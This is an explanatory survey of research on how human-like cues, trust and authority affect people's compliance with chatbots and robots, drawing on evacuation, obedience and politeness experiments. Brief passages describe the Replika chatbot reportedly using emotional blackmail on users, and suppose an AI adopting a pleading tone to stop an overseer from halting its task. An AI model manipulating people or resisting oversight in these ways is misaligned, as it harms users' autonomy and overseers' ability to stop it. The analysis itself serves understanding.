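# How AI systems can use human-likeness to gain human compliance

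## Why people treat machines as social partners

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or a personality, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and storms, and researchers have studied how they do it with computers since the early 1990s. The habit matters more with AI systems because they hold conversations, give advice and carry out work that a person then has to approve. Someone who partly treats such a system as a colleague may show it the courtesy or deference that colleagues get. The evidence is mixed on whether people then do what the system tells them.

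### The terms, and a case that pulls them apart

A human-like cue is any feature that invites anthropomorphism, such as a face, a body, a voice, a name, first-person speech, or a display of emotion. An embodied agent, which has a physical body in the same room as the person, can provide cues that a program on a screen cannot, such as touch. Anthropomorphism happens in the observer, and either it or the cue can occur without the other. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, point out that a robot's carefully built face may not make anyone see a mind behind it, and that people credit plain software with intentions its designers never tried to suggest.

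Compliance means doing what a system asks or recommends. It is a behaviour, so a questionnaire cannot measure it, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argued that people respond to technology socially, so trust influences how much they rely on it, especially when the system is too complicated to understand fully. They define trust roughly as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) apply this definition to automated driving, where a driver who trusts the car beyond its capabilities puts everyone on the road at risk. Relying on a system more than its reliability warrants is called overtrust.

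Persuasion changes someone's beliefs or actions by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A chatbot that tells an accountant that two invoices have the same number is making a claim the accountant can check. If it instead says that a second look would hurt its feelings, it gives the accountant nothing to check and can only succeed by bypassing their judgement.

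*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 American adults were asked which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, ranging from planning to guilt.

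People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match), but they did not take its advice more often. The correlation between rated consciousness and taking advice was −0.10, and the statistical analysis gave strong evidence against any positive link. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent did take its advice more often. So a person can see some sort of mind in a system, say they trust it, and still reject its advice on factual questions. The study is correlational because it did not vary how conscious ChatGPT seemed, and results from factual quizzes may not apply to personal advice, such as advice about a marriage.

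Trusting the advice also barely improved these participants' accuracy. They answered 62.7% of questions correctly on their own, and the advice was correct 62.5% of the time. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time, and their final accuracy was 63.1%.

### Computers as social actors

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the best-known explanation for social behaviour toward machines, that "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". They took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. It means that a familiar situation triggers a habit, and the person stops attending to facts that would count against following it. For example, someone who reads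 a fluent sentence on a screen starts following the rules of conversation and stops considering that a computer has no feelings to hurt.

Very few cues are thought to be enough for people to treat a machine as a social partner. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in a paper on whether people will switch off a robot that objects, list interactivity, language and a role that humans usually fill, such as teacher. They also repeat the common evolutionary explanation that for most of human history only humans behaved in richly social ways, so mistaking a thing for a person was the safer error. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) adds a further condition from the same literature, that people must see the machine as the source of the message. A telephone doesn't meet this condition, because the words come from the person on the other end. A chatbot easily meets it and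 also provides the social cues.

People tend to rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a classic paper, tested whether people do the same with computers. Participants worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on that same computer, on an identical computer elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favourable ratings. Nass and colleagues got the same result in a second study with talking computers. Each study had 30 participants, about ten per condition, and measured only ratings, so neither tested whether people would do something for a computer that asked them to.

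An earlier experiment, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), came closer to testing compliance. In it, 56 students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was the student's own, reordered in a fixed way, so it differed equally from every student's. The computer's comments were the same in all conditions. Some students were told they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and some were told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation.

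The shared evaluation moved students' final rankings significantly closer to the computer's. The team label had no effect on that or any other measure, although Nass and colleagues considered it stronger than the labels that work in many studies of human groups. They took the result as evidence that people form teams with computers. But the purely social cue failed, and the one that worked gave students a stake in the computer's performance. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists in-group favouritism toward computers among this tradition's findings, but this experiment does not fully support that summary.

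Two later studies failed to reproduce the early results. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch ran a conceptual replication of the politeness study with robots, and their data did not support the hypotheses. In 2023, Heyselaar directly repeated the 1994 experiment with desktop computers. *One size fits all?*, a paper on human–robot interaction, reports that participants no longer treated the computers as they would treat people. Heyselaar proposed that the effect may occur only with emerging technology and fade as a device becomes ordinary.

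Under the novelty explanation, the theory could still apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the effect to hold for language models because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. But the effect found in groups of ten people may never have been as large or as general as it looked. Robots are also a problem for the novelty explanation. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate toward robots than toward humans on a task built to measure consideration, even after the researchers had adapted it to robots. One can reply that robots are no longer new either, but the theory can't be disproved if a technology counts as "emerging" only when the effect appears.

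After the failed replication, researchers can no longer assume that every interactive machine triggers human social rules. But neither the replication nor the original experiments, which were mostly single sessions with fixed-rule computers, showed how people behave with a system that remembers last week's conversation. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the theory should be revised because people, technologies and the ways people use them have all changed. They think people have by now learned separate habits for dealing with media, and apply those.

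### When people see a human in the machine

Researchers also disagree about the thinking behind people's social responses to machines. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their results because their participants knew, and said, that computers do not warrant human treatment. The participants were polite out of habit, without thinking of the computer as a person. Lombard and Xu (2021) think that mindless habit and anthropomorphism can both play a part and belong in one theory. This seems right for systems that talk about their own feelings, since some users clearly do come to believe that these systems have an inner life.

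Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, offer a theory of when such beliefs arise. It has three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they fall back on that knowledge when it comes easily to mind and seems to apply. A face or a fluent reply makes it seem to apply.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to explain and predict what is around them. "It doesn't want to connect" is a poor theory of a printer, but it is a theory.
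- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it are more likely to find it in things.

Because two of the factors depend entirely on the observer, the same machine can seem very different to different people. Phillips and de Visser describe a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One onlooker decides that it is frightened, and another that it is being polite. An engineer may know that the robot does not use the eyes to see, and that a designer added them to get this kind of reaction.

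People who anthropomorphize a machine more do not necessarily obey it more. In the population quiz, people who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious than others did, but took its advice less often. Their higher ratings are consistent with the sociality factor, though Colombatto and colleagues did not measure loneliness.

### Three routes to compliance

People may follow an AI system's recommendation for different reasons. They may treat the system as a person, so that refusing feels rude, or they feel they owe it a favour, or they do not want to upset it. They may instead treat it as an accurate machine, which does not require it to seem human. Their compliance then depends on perceived competence, meaning how intelligent or accurate they believe the system to be, whatever its true accuracy. This can explain a good deal of bad compliance, possibly including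 that of the people who followed an emergency robot they had just seen fail. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Finally, the system's arguments may persuade them, in which case the same words on paper would have worked as well.

A good experiment rules out some of these influences so that it can study the others. In the population quiz, the advice was only the name of a country, so it contained no argument that could persuade anyone. In the desert task, the computer gave reasons, but every student read the same ones, so they cannot explain the difference between groups.

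To isolate the person route, an experimenter builds two versions of a system that give the same advice in the same situation, one with human-like cues and one without, and assigns people to them at random. Many researchers do this with a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. The measure is then a subtraction:

*compliance difference = share who comply with the human-like version − share who comply with the plain version*

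In an invented example, 300 warehouse managers must decide whether to reroute a shipment. Of 100 who receive no advice, 30 reroute it. Of 100 who read a plain text recommendation to reroute, 54 do. Of 100 who hear the same recommendation from an assistant with a name and a warm voice, 62 do. The compliance difference is 62 − 54 = 8 percentage points. Reporting only that 62% of managers obeyed a human-like AI would be accurate but misleading, because 30 of those points would have occurred without any AI and another 24 with the text recommendation.

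Even the 8-point difference would be uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and an experimenter would need roughly 600 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. Many studies in this field are far smaller, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that there is no effect.

The subtraction has other weaknesses. A warm voice may also make the assistant sound cleverer, in which case some of the 8 points belong to the accurate-machine route. Colombatto and colleagues raise this problem about earlier work, where changing a system's appearance changes several beliefs about its mind at once. Experimenters can at least ask participants how competent each version seemed. The subtraction also underestimates the effect of anthropomorphism, because some people will anthropomorphise the text box and the difference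 leaves out whatever that adds. To study overtrust, experimenters have to run the comparison with wrong advice, since following good advice from a friendly voice harms nobody.

### What it means to "exploit" human-likeness

Companies sometimes design human-like cues into their products because the cues make money. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites reports that the companion chatbot Replika has used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades.

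Training can also produce these cues without anyone intending it. If users give higher scores to replies that sound fond of them, and developers train a model on those scores, the model will start to sound fond of people.

The remaining possibility is that the system itself uses human-like cues to reach a goal. This possibility matters most to an overseer, a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, but it is also the hardest to establish. If a chatbot apologises warmly to everyone, that shows only that it has a warm style. Better evidence would be a system that adopts a pleading tone when an overseer is about to stop its task, and drops it when pleading would gain nothing. Company documents could show whether the cues were designed, and comparing a model before and after training could show whether training produced them, but neither would show whether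 the system was pursuing a goal.

### Is human-like design a deception?

Babel and colleagues argue that human-like design is often deceptive, whatever the designer intended. In their view, a human face on a robot shows something false, and a chatbot's "I think" hides the calculation that produced the sentence. They class this as a dark pattern, an interface design that exploits users' biases to push them into unwanted actions. They sort systems into four levels. A robot vacuum that doesn't speak is at level 0 because nothing about it implies that it is human. A level 1 system has some human features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine, and they want this to be the norm for most uses. A coach that says "I believe in you!" is at level 2 because the words imply an agent behind them, and they think such a system needs a strong justification, such as better learning or health. Systems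 that claim emotions or a lasting self are at level 3, which they would allow only in rare cases, such as life-or-death situations.

The paper's argument is inconsistent because it defines deception as deliberate but also counts designs whose makers did not intend to deceive. A designer who knows about the effect and leaves it uncorrected could be said to deceive by omission, and the paper leans toward this view. But that does not cover cues that emerge from training before anyone notices them. Those cues may mislead people just as badly, and "hazard" describes them better than "deception".

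Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, use "hazard" to mean a condition that creates the potential for harm. They deny that anthropomorphism is harmful in itself, since it can help people interact smoothly with a system and even judge how much to trust it. Phillips and de Visser go further and treat human-likeness as adjustable feature by feature. A hospital, for example, might want a robot that lacks the facial cues that lead patients to see a moral decision-maker but keeps the other human-like features that help staff work with it. They doubt that anyone could stop people anthropomorphising altogether, and the fact that some owners name their robot vacuums suggests they are right. Babel and colleagues concede that a robot that keeps disclaiming any agency may make a poor tutor or companion.

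## People who followed robots they had seen fail

In 2016, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported that every participant in the main part of an experiment followed a robot's directions during a mock office fire, including those who had just watched the same robot lose its way. Later papers often cite the experiment as a case of overtrust. It fits less well with the idea that human-likeness wins compliance, because the robot had arms to point with but no face, and looked more like equipment than a person.

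### The office fire

Paul Robinette and four colleagues published the experiment as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer first followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, so this was a Wizard of Oz study. In the main study, the robot led 13 people straight to the conference room, but for the other 13 it went to the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice.

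Each volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in a conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off a smoke alarm. Nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

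The group had only 13 people, but all of them followed the robot. If a quarter of people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, all 13 would follow it in only about one in 40 such experiments. So the true rate of following, for people like these in that building, was probably above 75%.

It is harder to say whether the 13 were wrong to follow. There was smoke in the hallway they had come through, so it was sensible to look for another exit, and a robot that cannot find a meeting room may still be able to lead people to a fire exit. The team also did not test a lit arrow or printed sign pointing to the back exit, so there is no way to tell how much of the compliance any official-looking signal would have produced.

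Participants' reports suggest that many barely considered another way out. Wagner, one of the experimenters, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few people noticed the exit sign. Participants concentrated on the robot and said they trusted it. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, although they reported more confusion. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues add in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the doorway they had entered through.

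The team then tested exploratory variants on another 16 people. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. People still followed it when the alarm went off. Wagner's slides list five people for a variant with an immobilised robot and six for one with plainly wrong guidance, which leaves five for the broken robot. In the wrong-guidance variant, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most of the six did not leave by the safe route they knew. They did not necessarily obey the robot, since they could also have stood still. The institute's article reports only that "some" followed the directions, and Washburn and colleagues describe these participants as distrusting the robot. The groups are too small to settle much, but the results suggest that an error during the emergency worried people more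 than an earlier one.

### The virtual fires

The result surprised the team because many people in their simulations had stopped using the robot after a single mistake. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. In the first maze, the robot led some people straight to the exit and took others on a long detour. For a third group, it stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one version of the experiment, participants were offered a cash bonus that shrank with time. In the other, the researchers announced an emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

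In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner used a simulation closer to the physical experiment. A virtual robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to escape. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports a later version in which some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table gives the share who followed the robot in each experiment. The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot the first time.

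| Experiment | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical office fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Virtual office fire | 71% | 24% |
| Virtual maze, emergency | 97% | 52% |
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Later virtual office fire, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Later virtual office fire, crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |

Fewer people followed the robot after bad guidance in every simulation, but the drop ranged from 13 to 47 percentage points. Results differed even between the two virtual office fires without a crowd, so there was no single consistent virtual finding for the physical experiment to overturn. The later virtual figures are also for a robot that led people all the way out. When virtual robots stood at junctions and pointed, only 27% of people followed after good guidance and 19% after bad, whereas everyone followed a pointing robot in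 the real building. In the cash version of the maze, many people used the failed robot again even though they said they did not trust it.

Several things may explain why people in the building behaved so differently. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that people rely on a robot more when they feel real danger, and that following a robot lets them share the blame with it if things go badly. The low realism scores count against the first idea. A more mundane explanation is that the online participants could see another way out. The virtual office had a clearly visible exit sign, and of the 149 people who ignored the robot, 126 took the nearby marked exit. In the real building few people noticed the sign, so many of them may not have been choosing between two exits. The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Robinette and colleagues say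 it is difficult to know which setting comes closer to a real fire.

### Apologies at the right moment

The virtual office study, which analysed 319 people, also tested whether a robot that had taken the roundabout route could get people to follow it again. The robot used a speech bubble either to apologise for taking so long or to promise to be a better guide. Neither message significantly raised the share who followed it later if it appeared on reaching the meeting room, but both did if they appeared during the fire. People then followed the robot about as often as one that had never gone wrong. An empty speech bubble made no significant difference, so the messages did more than draw attention to the robot.

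Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to apologize until the next time it needs someone's trust. The evidence for waiting is better for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly in their effect. The analysis also excluded people who could not later identify the robot's message, so it provides little evidence about those who weren't paying attention.

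An apology is a human-like cue, but the statement "This exit is closer" also restored compliance, without expressing regret or making a promise. The apology's success therefore may not show that human-like cues can restore compliance just when a person ought to be careful. The statement was misleading because the marked exit was about as near, but the participants did not check this.

### Odd requests in ordinary places

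Other researchers have tested faulty or suspicious robots without a fire. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) asked 40 people to imagine visiting a friend for lunch, in a real house at the University of Hertfordshire. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received them. For some participants the robot worked properly, and for others it carried out the wrong commands and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then asked both groups to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, using a password it gave them.

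Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 poured the juice. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. With only 40 people in two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, particularly on whether its effects could be undone, which counts against the idea that participants would do anything the robot said.

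At Harvard, Serena Booth remotely controlled a knee-high robot on wheels that asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. They did not know that they were in an experiment. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 3 of 16 people on their own let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When it asked to be let out instead, 4 of 10 individuals helped. *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016) adds that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access, and that another ran away and called security. When the robot carried cookies and posed as a delivery service, 76% of individuals let it in.

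According to Wagner's slides, 15 people said in interviews afterwards that they had considered that the robot might have a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Booth and colleagues call this overtrust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive or carry risk. But someone who thinks of a bomb and still opens the door does not seem to hold that belief. Either the bomb occurred to them only in the interview, or they opened the door for a reason other than trust.

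Washburn and colleagues ran their own experiment in a university library, where students followed a delivery robot and dropped off packages at increasingly awkward stops. The first stop was a public help desk, and the second was a common room that looked private. Of the 11 students who were alone and had unlabelled packages, 9 left theirs on the floor outside the room, while both pairs of friends went in. When the packages had names on them, three of the four students who were alone went in. The last stop was a door with a sign warning that it was an emergency exit and that an alarm would sound.

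Nobody opened that door, even when the robot waited in front of it for a minute. All three participants who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning. Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot. However, it only beeped, and people said they weren't sure what it wanted, so this is a poor test of whether they would have obeyed a clear request. The nudging result is more useful because, as with the dark room at Georgia Tech, people doubted a robot that was visibly failing when they had to decide.

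### Other reasons to follow a robot

#### Time pressure

The Georgia Tech researchers guessed that the urgency of the fire had turned the robot into an authority figure. Urgency can't be the whole explanation. Nobody was hurrying the lunch guests in Hertfordshire, and most online participants with 30 seconds to escape abandoned the faulty robot. In the mazes, 70% of people chose the robot at the outset in the emergency version, compared with 85% in the cash version. Many of those who turned it down said they would not trust a machine with their survival.

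Time pressure may narrow people's attention whether or not a robot is human-like, which would help explain why so few of them noticed the exit sign. In the library study, the robot's speech may have done the same. Participants noticed an emergency door right beside them in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only beeped, but in none of 6 trials when it talked. These numbers are too small to rule out chance.

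#### The official label

People may obey a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" as they would a person in uniform. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested this in a virtual fire in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. The robot had already made mistakes, and a crowd was running the other way. When the robot gave no message, 12% of people followed it. This rose to 22% when it only invited them to follow, 25% when it added "because I am a robot", 32% when it added "because I am an emergency robot", and 44% when it added "because I know the closest exit".

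Each group had about 60 people, so the 7-point difference between "robot" and "emergency robot" could be chance. People also stopped following virtual robots that carried similar signs. "Because I am a robot" is modelled on Ellen Langer's test of mindlessness, in which an empty reason raised compliance, but here it added almost nothing to the effect of the invitation alone. The most effective message gave people a relevant reason, but it was false because both exits were equally far away.

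A label can give authority to a machine with no human features. Designers disagree about whether evacuation robots should use such authority. Wagner thinks they should look and act like authority figures, because many people ignore fire alarms. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives overtrust as one reason to have robots keep out of people's way instead of guiding them.

#### Trust in the experiment

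People who volunteer for a university study have good reason to think that nobody will let them come to harm. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), a follow-up paper by the Hertfordshire team, reports how their 40 participants explained their actions. Eight mentioned the experiment unprompted, and 26 said they had simply followed instructions. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. The paper acknowledges that participants may feel safe because they know a university has approved the study, and that an ethics board is unlikely to approve one with real danger. Washburn and colleagues add that volunteering already means agreeing to a small request, which makes it easier to agree to a larger one.

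On this view, the participants rightly trusted the experiment, not the robot. They would have trusted a cardboard arrow in the same way, so human-likeness is not needed to explain their behaviour. The dormitory study is the best check on this, because its participants had not volunteered for an experiment. Only 19% of individuals helped a robot that asked to come in, but the comparison is imperfect because opening a locked building is a bigger favour than watering a plant with juice. The cookie deliveries also show that a robot can get high compliance without an experimenter in the background. Even if the objection is right, the laboratory results are still relevant to ordinary life. A building manager is responsible for a robot in an office lobby, and people may assume that somebody has checked it.

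#### Politeness

Politeness toward a robot does require human-likeness, or at least a machine that people treat as a social partner. A lunch guest may feel it would be rude to argue with the host's assistant. None of these studies isolated politeness, but the dormitory results don't suggest that it was the main cause. If it were, people alone with the robot should have found it hardest to refuse its request for help, but they refused far more often than groups did. Participants in the laboratory may also have been acting partly out of politeness to the researcher, which doesn't depend on what the robot looks like.

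#### Curiosity

Some people comply with a robot because they are curious about what it will do. In the emergency maze, 31 of 60 people chose the robot again after it had failed, and 13 of those 31 gave curiosity as a reason. One student at Harvard admitted that she had let the robot in for a Snapchat video. This curiosity depends more on the robot being unusual than on it being human-like, so it should fade as robots become common.

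#### Student samples

Most of the Georgia Tech volunteers and all of those in the library were college students, who may be more used to doing what a researcher asks, or keener on robots. But the Hertfordshire participants were aged from 19 to 60, and most of them poured the juice. The online participants were more varied than the Georgia Tech volunteers and less forgiving of the robot, but they were also in a simulation, so we can't separate the effect of the more varied sample from that of the simulation. Physical evacuation experiments remain rare and small. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) had 14 participants.

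### Belief that the machine knows better

After the office fire, Wagner explained that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". A Hertfordshire participant similarly said, "I would expect of a robot to always give me the right answer". *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot, most often assuming that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many of those who suspected a malfunction still followed the robot's recommendation. This kind of compliance comes from expecting machines to be accurate, and looking human might even weaken it, since the robot's advantage was that people did not expect it to forget things as a person would.

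The evacuation robot's arms were its most human feature, and the team had chosen them because they gave clear directions. In tests of several designs, people understood a robot with arms better than one that could only move. But the team did not compare more and less human-like robots in the office fire, so the results can't show whether the arms or any other human feature made people follow the robot. Six years later, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's laboratory, described how a robot's human-likeness affects evacuees' decisions as speculative.

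## Obedience and deference to machines in authority

A robot that points to an exit in a burning building is helping people do something they already want to do. Other experimenters have put robots in charge of tasks that people would rather refuse or stop. Most of them borrow from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

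Milgram told volunteers that they would play the "teacher" in a study of learning. They had to press a switch to give the "learner" an electric shock after each mistake, and each shock was stronger than the last. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter gave a fixed series of increasingly firm prompts. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a psychology teaching text, 65% of people in the baseline version went all the way to 450 volts. In other versions the figure ranged from 0% to 92.5%, depending on factors such as how close the learner was and whether the experimenter was in the room.

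Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, ran a milder version of Milgram's experiment in Poland. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. The supposed shocks stopped at 150 volts, on the tenth button, because ethical rules no longer allow anything stronger. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group (90%) pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8.

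A result of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate between about 70% and 97%, which is enough to show that most people like these will follow such orders from a robot in a university laboratory. Grzyb and colleagues also conclude that it made no difference who gave the orders. But a study of 40 people is too small to show that the robot had as much authority as the professor, because the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

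The 150-volt limit further weakens the comparison. In an earlier Polish study described by the British Psychological Society, 90% of people also went as far as the tenth button for a human experimenter. A difference between two authorities is hard to detect when nearly everyone obeys, and nobody knows at what voltage people would stop obeying a robot.

Trust in the university may explain part of this obedience, as it may have in the Hertfordshire house. In a 2024 experiment with 40 people per condition, Doliński found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically in the room, and less when the learner was in the room. The robot's presence may have had some of the same effect as the experimenter's. Testing this would have required a third group that took the same orders from a loudspeaker.

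### Robots that supervise dull work

At the University of Manitoba, Derek Cormier, James Young and others replaced the electric shocks of Milgram's obedience experiments with a tedious task. Young and Cormier describe the experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants sat at a computer and changed the extensions of image files by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave at any time. Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prompts, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue".

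Half the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter. The other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. With the actor, 86% of participants worked to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot, tried to reason with it and offered compromises, and many then went back to their task of renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

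IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* adds that a hidden person controlled the robot and gave it less varied replies than the actor's, so the two supervisors differed in more than their bodies. The article also quotes the original paper's caution that participants may have attributed the robot's authority to a person, such as a professor who they thought wanted the data, in which case they were obeying that person and not the robot.

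The Manitoba team then varied the robot's appearance and found no effect on obedience (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*). About 46% of people obeyed a small humanoid, 38% a disc-shaped robot, and 50% a machine that looked like a computer server. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for the humanoid. Still, the results count against the idea that people obey robots because robots look human.

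Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the renaming task with Pepper, another humanoid robot. In their study, 63% of people obeyed the robot, compared with 75% who obeyed a human supervisor. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. They renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23, according to SWPS University, where the team works. The robot's two averages cannot both describe a typical person, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few people who almost stopped working probably raised the average time per file, so the 37% drop in files is a better guide to how much less people did under the robot.

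*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) used a task that people might have had some reason to continue. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, supposedly before a test. Each time they asked to move on to the test, a coach told them to keep practising, and the researchers measured how long they went on between the first request and the fifth. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot, or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. On a 100-point scale of human-like appearance, the Nao scores about 46 and the vacuum cleaner less than 1, yet people practised for just under 10 minutes with each robot and more than twice as long with the woman.

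A second experiment used US Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. Baxter got no more compliance than the small robots, and the cadets stayed with the robots no longer than the civilians had. The human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most people in the pool were first-years, so she differed from the robots in rank as well as in being human. The robots all had the same synthetic voice and script, so the study provides little evidence about robots that talk or behave more like people.

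Researchers have also had machines give embarrassing orders. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) asked 60 women to do 18 increasingly awkward things, such as singing, galloping like a horse and pocketing a pen on the way out. Half received the orders from an animated character on a screen, and half from a woman on a video call. The two groups obeyed about equally and reported similar levels of stress and shame. The paper also describes an experiment by Menne in which a Nao robot or a human gave eight such orders. The table compares the studies that reported a figure for each kind of authority.

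| Task | Machine in charge | Human in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Giving electric shocks, up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Embarrassing tasks (Menne) | 76% | 77% |
| Renaming files, Nao robot | 46% | 86% |
| Renaming files, Pepper robot | 63% | 75% |
| Extra practice with radar images, civilians | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Extra practice with radar images, cadets | 9 minutes | 28 minutes |

Robots did about as well as humans at getting people through short, unpleasant tasks, but worse at keeping them at long, dull ones, perhaps because a long task gives people more chances to ask themselves why they are still doing it. The human in Schneeberger's study appeared only on a screen, which may also matter, since Doliński's result suggests that people obey an absent experimenter less. Both explanations are guesses, because no one has varied only the length of the task.

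### Peers, bosses and groups of robots

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) found that a robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. If people obeyed robots as they obey human superiors, the authority would have been more persuasive. In the study, people did difficult attention and memory tasks, and a Pepper robot tried to get them to change their answers to its own. The robot was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones.

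Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the robot in authority persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women, and Saunderson speculated that the men felt threatened. The 32 participants were split between two roles, so each percentage is probably based on only about eight people.

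People may also have listened to the peer robot partly because a human scientist had visibly endorsed it. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, the peer robot worked alongside Saunderson, who played the researcher himself. The authority robot played the researcher and was the only "person" the participants dealt with.

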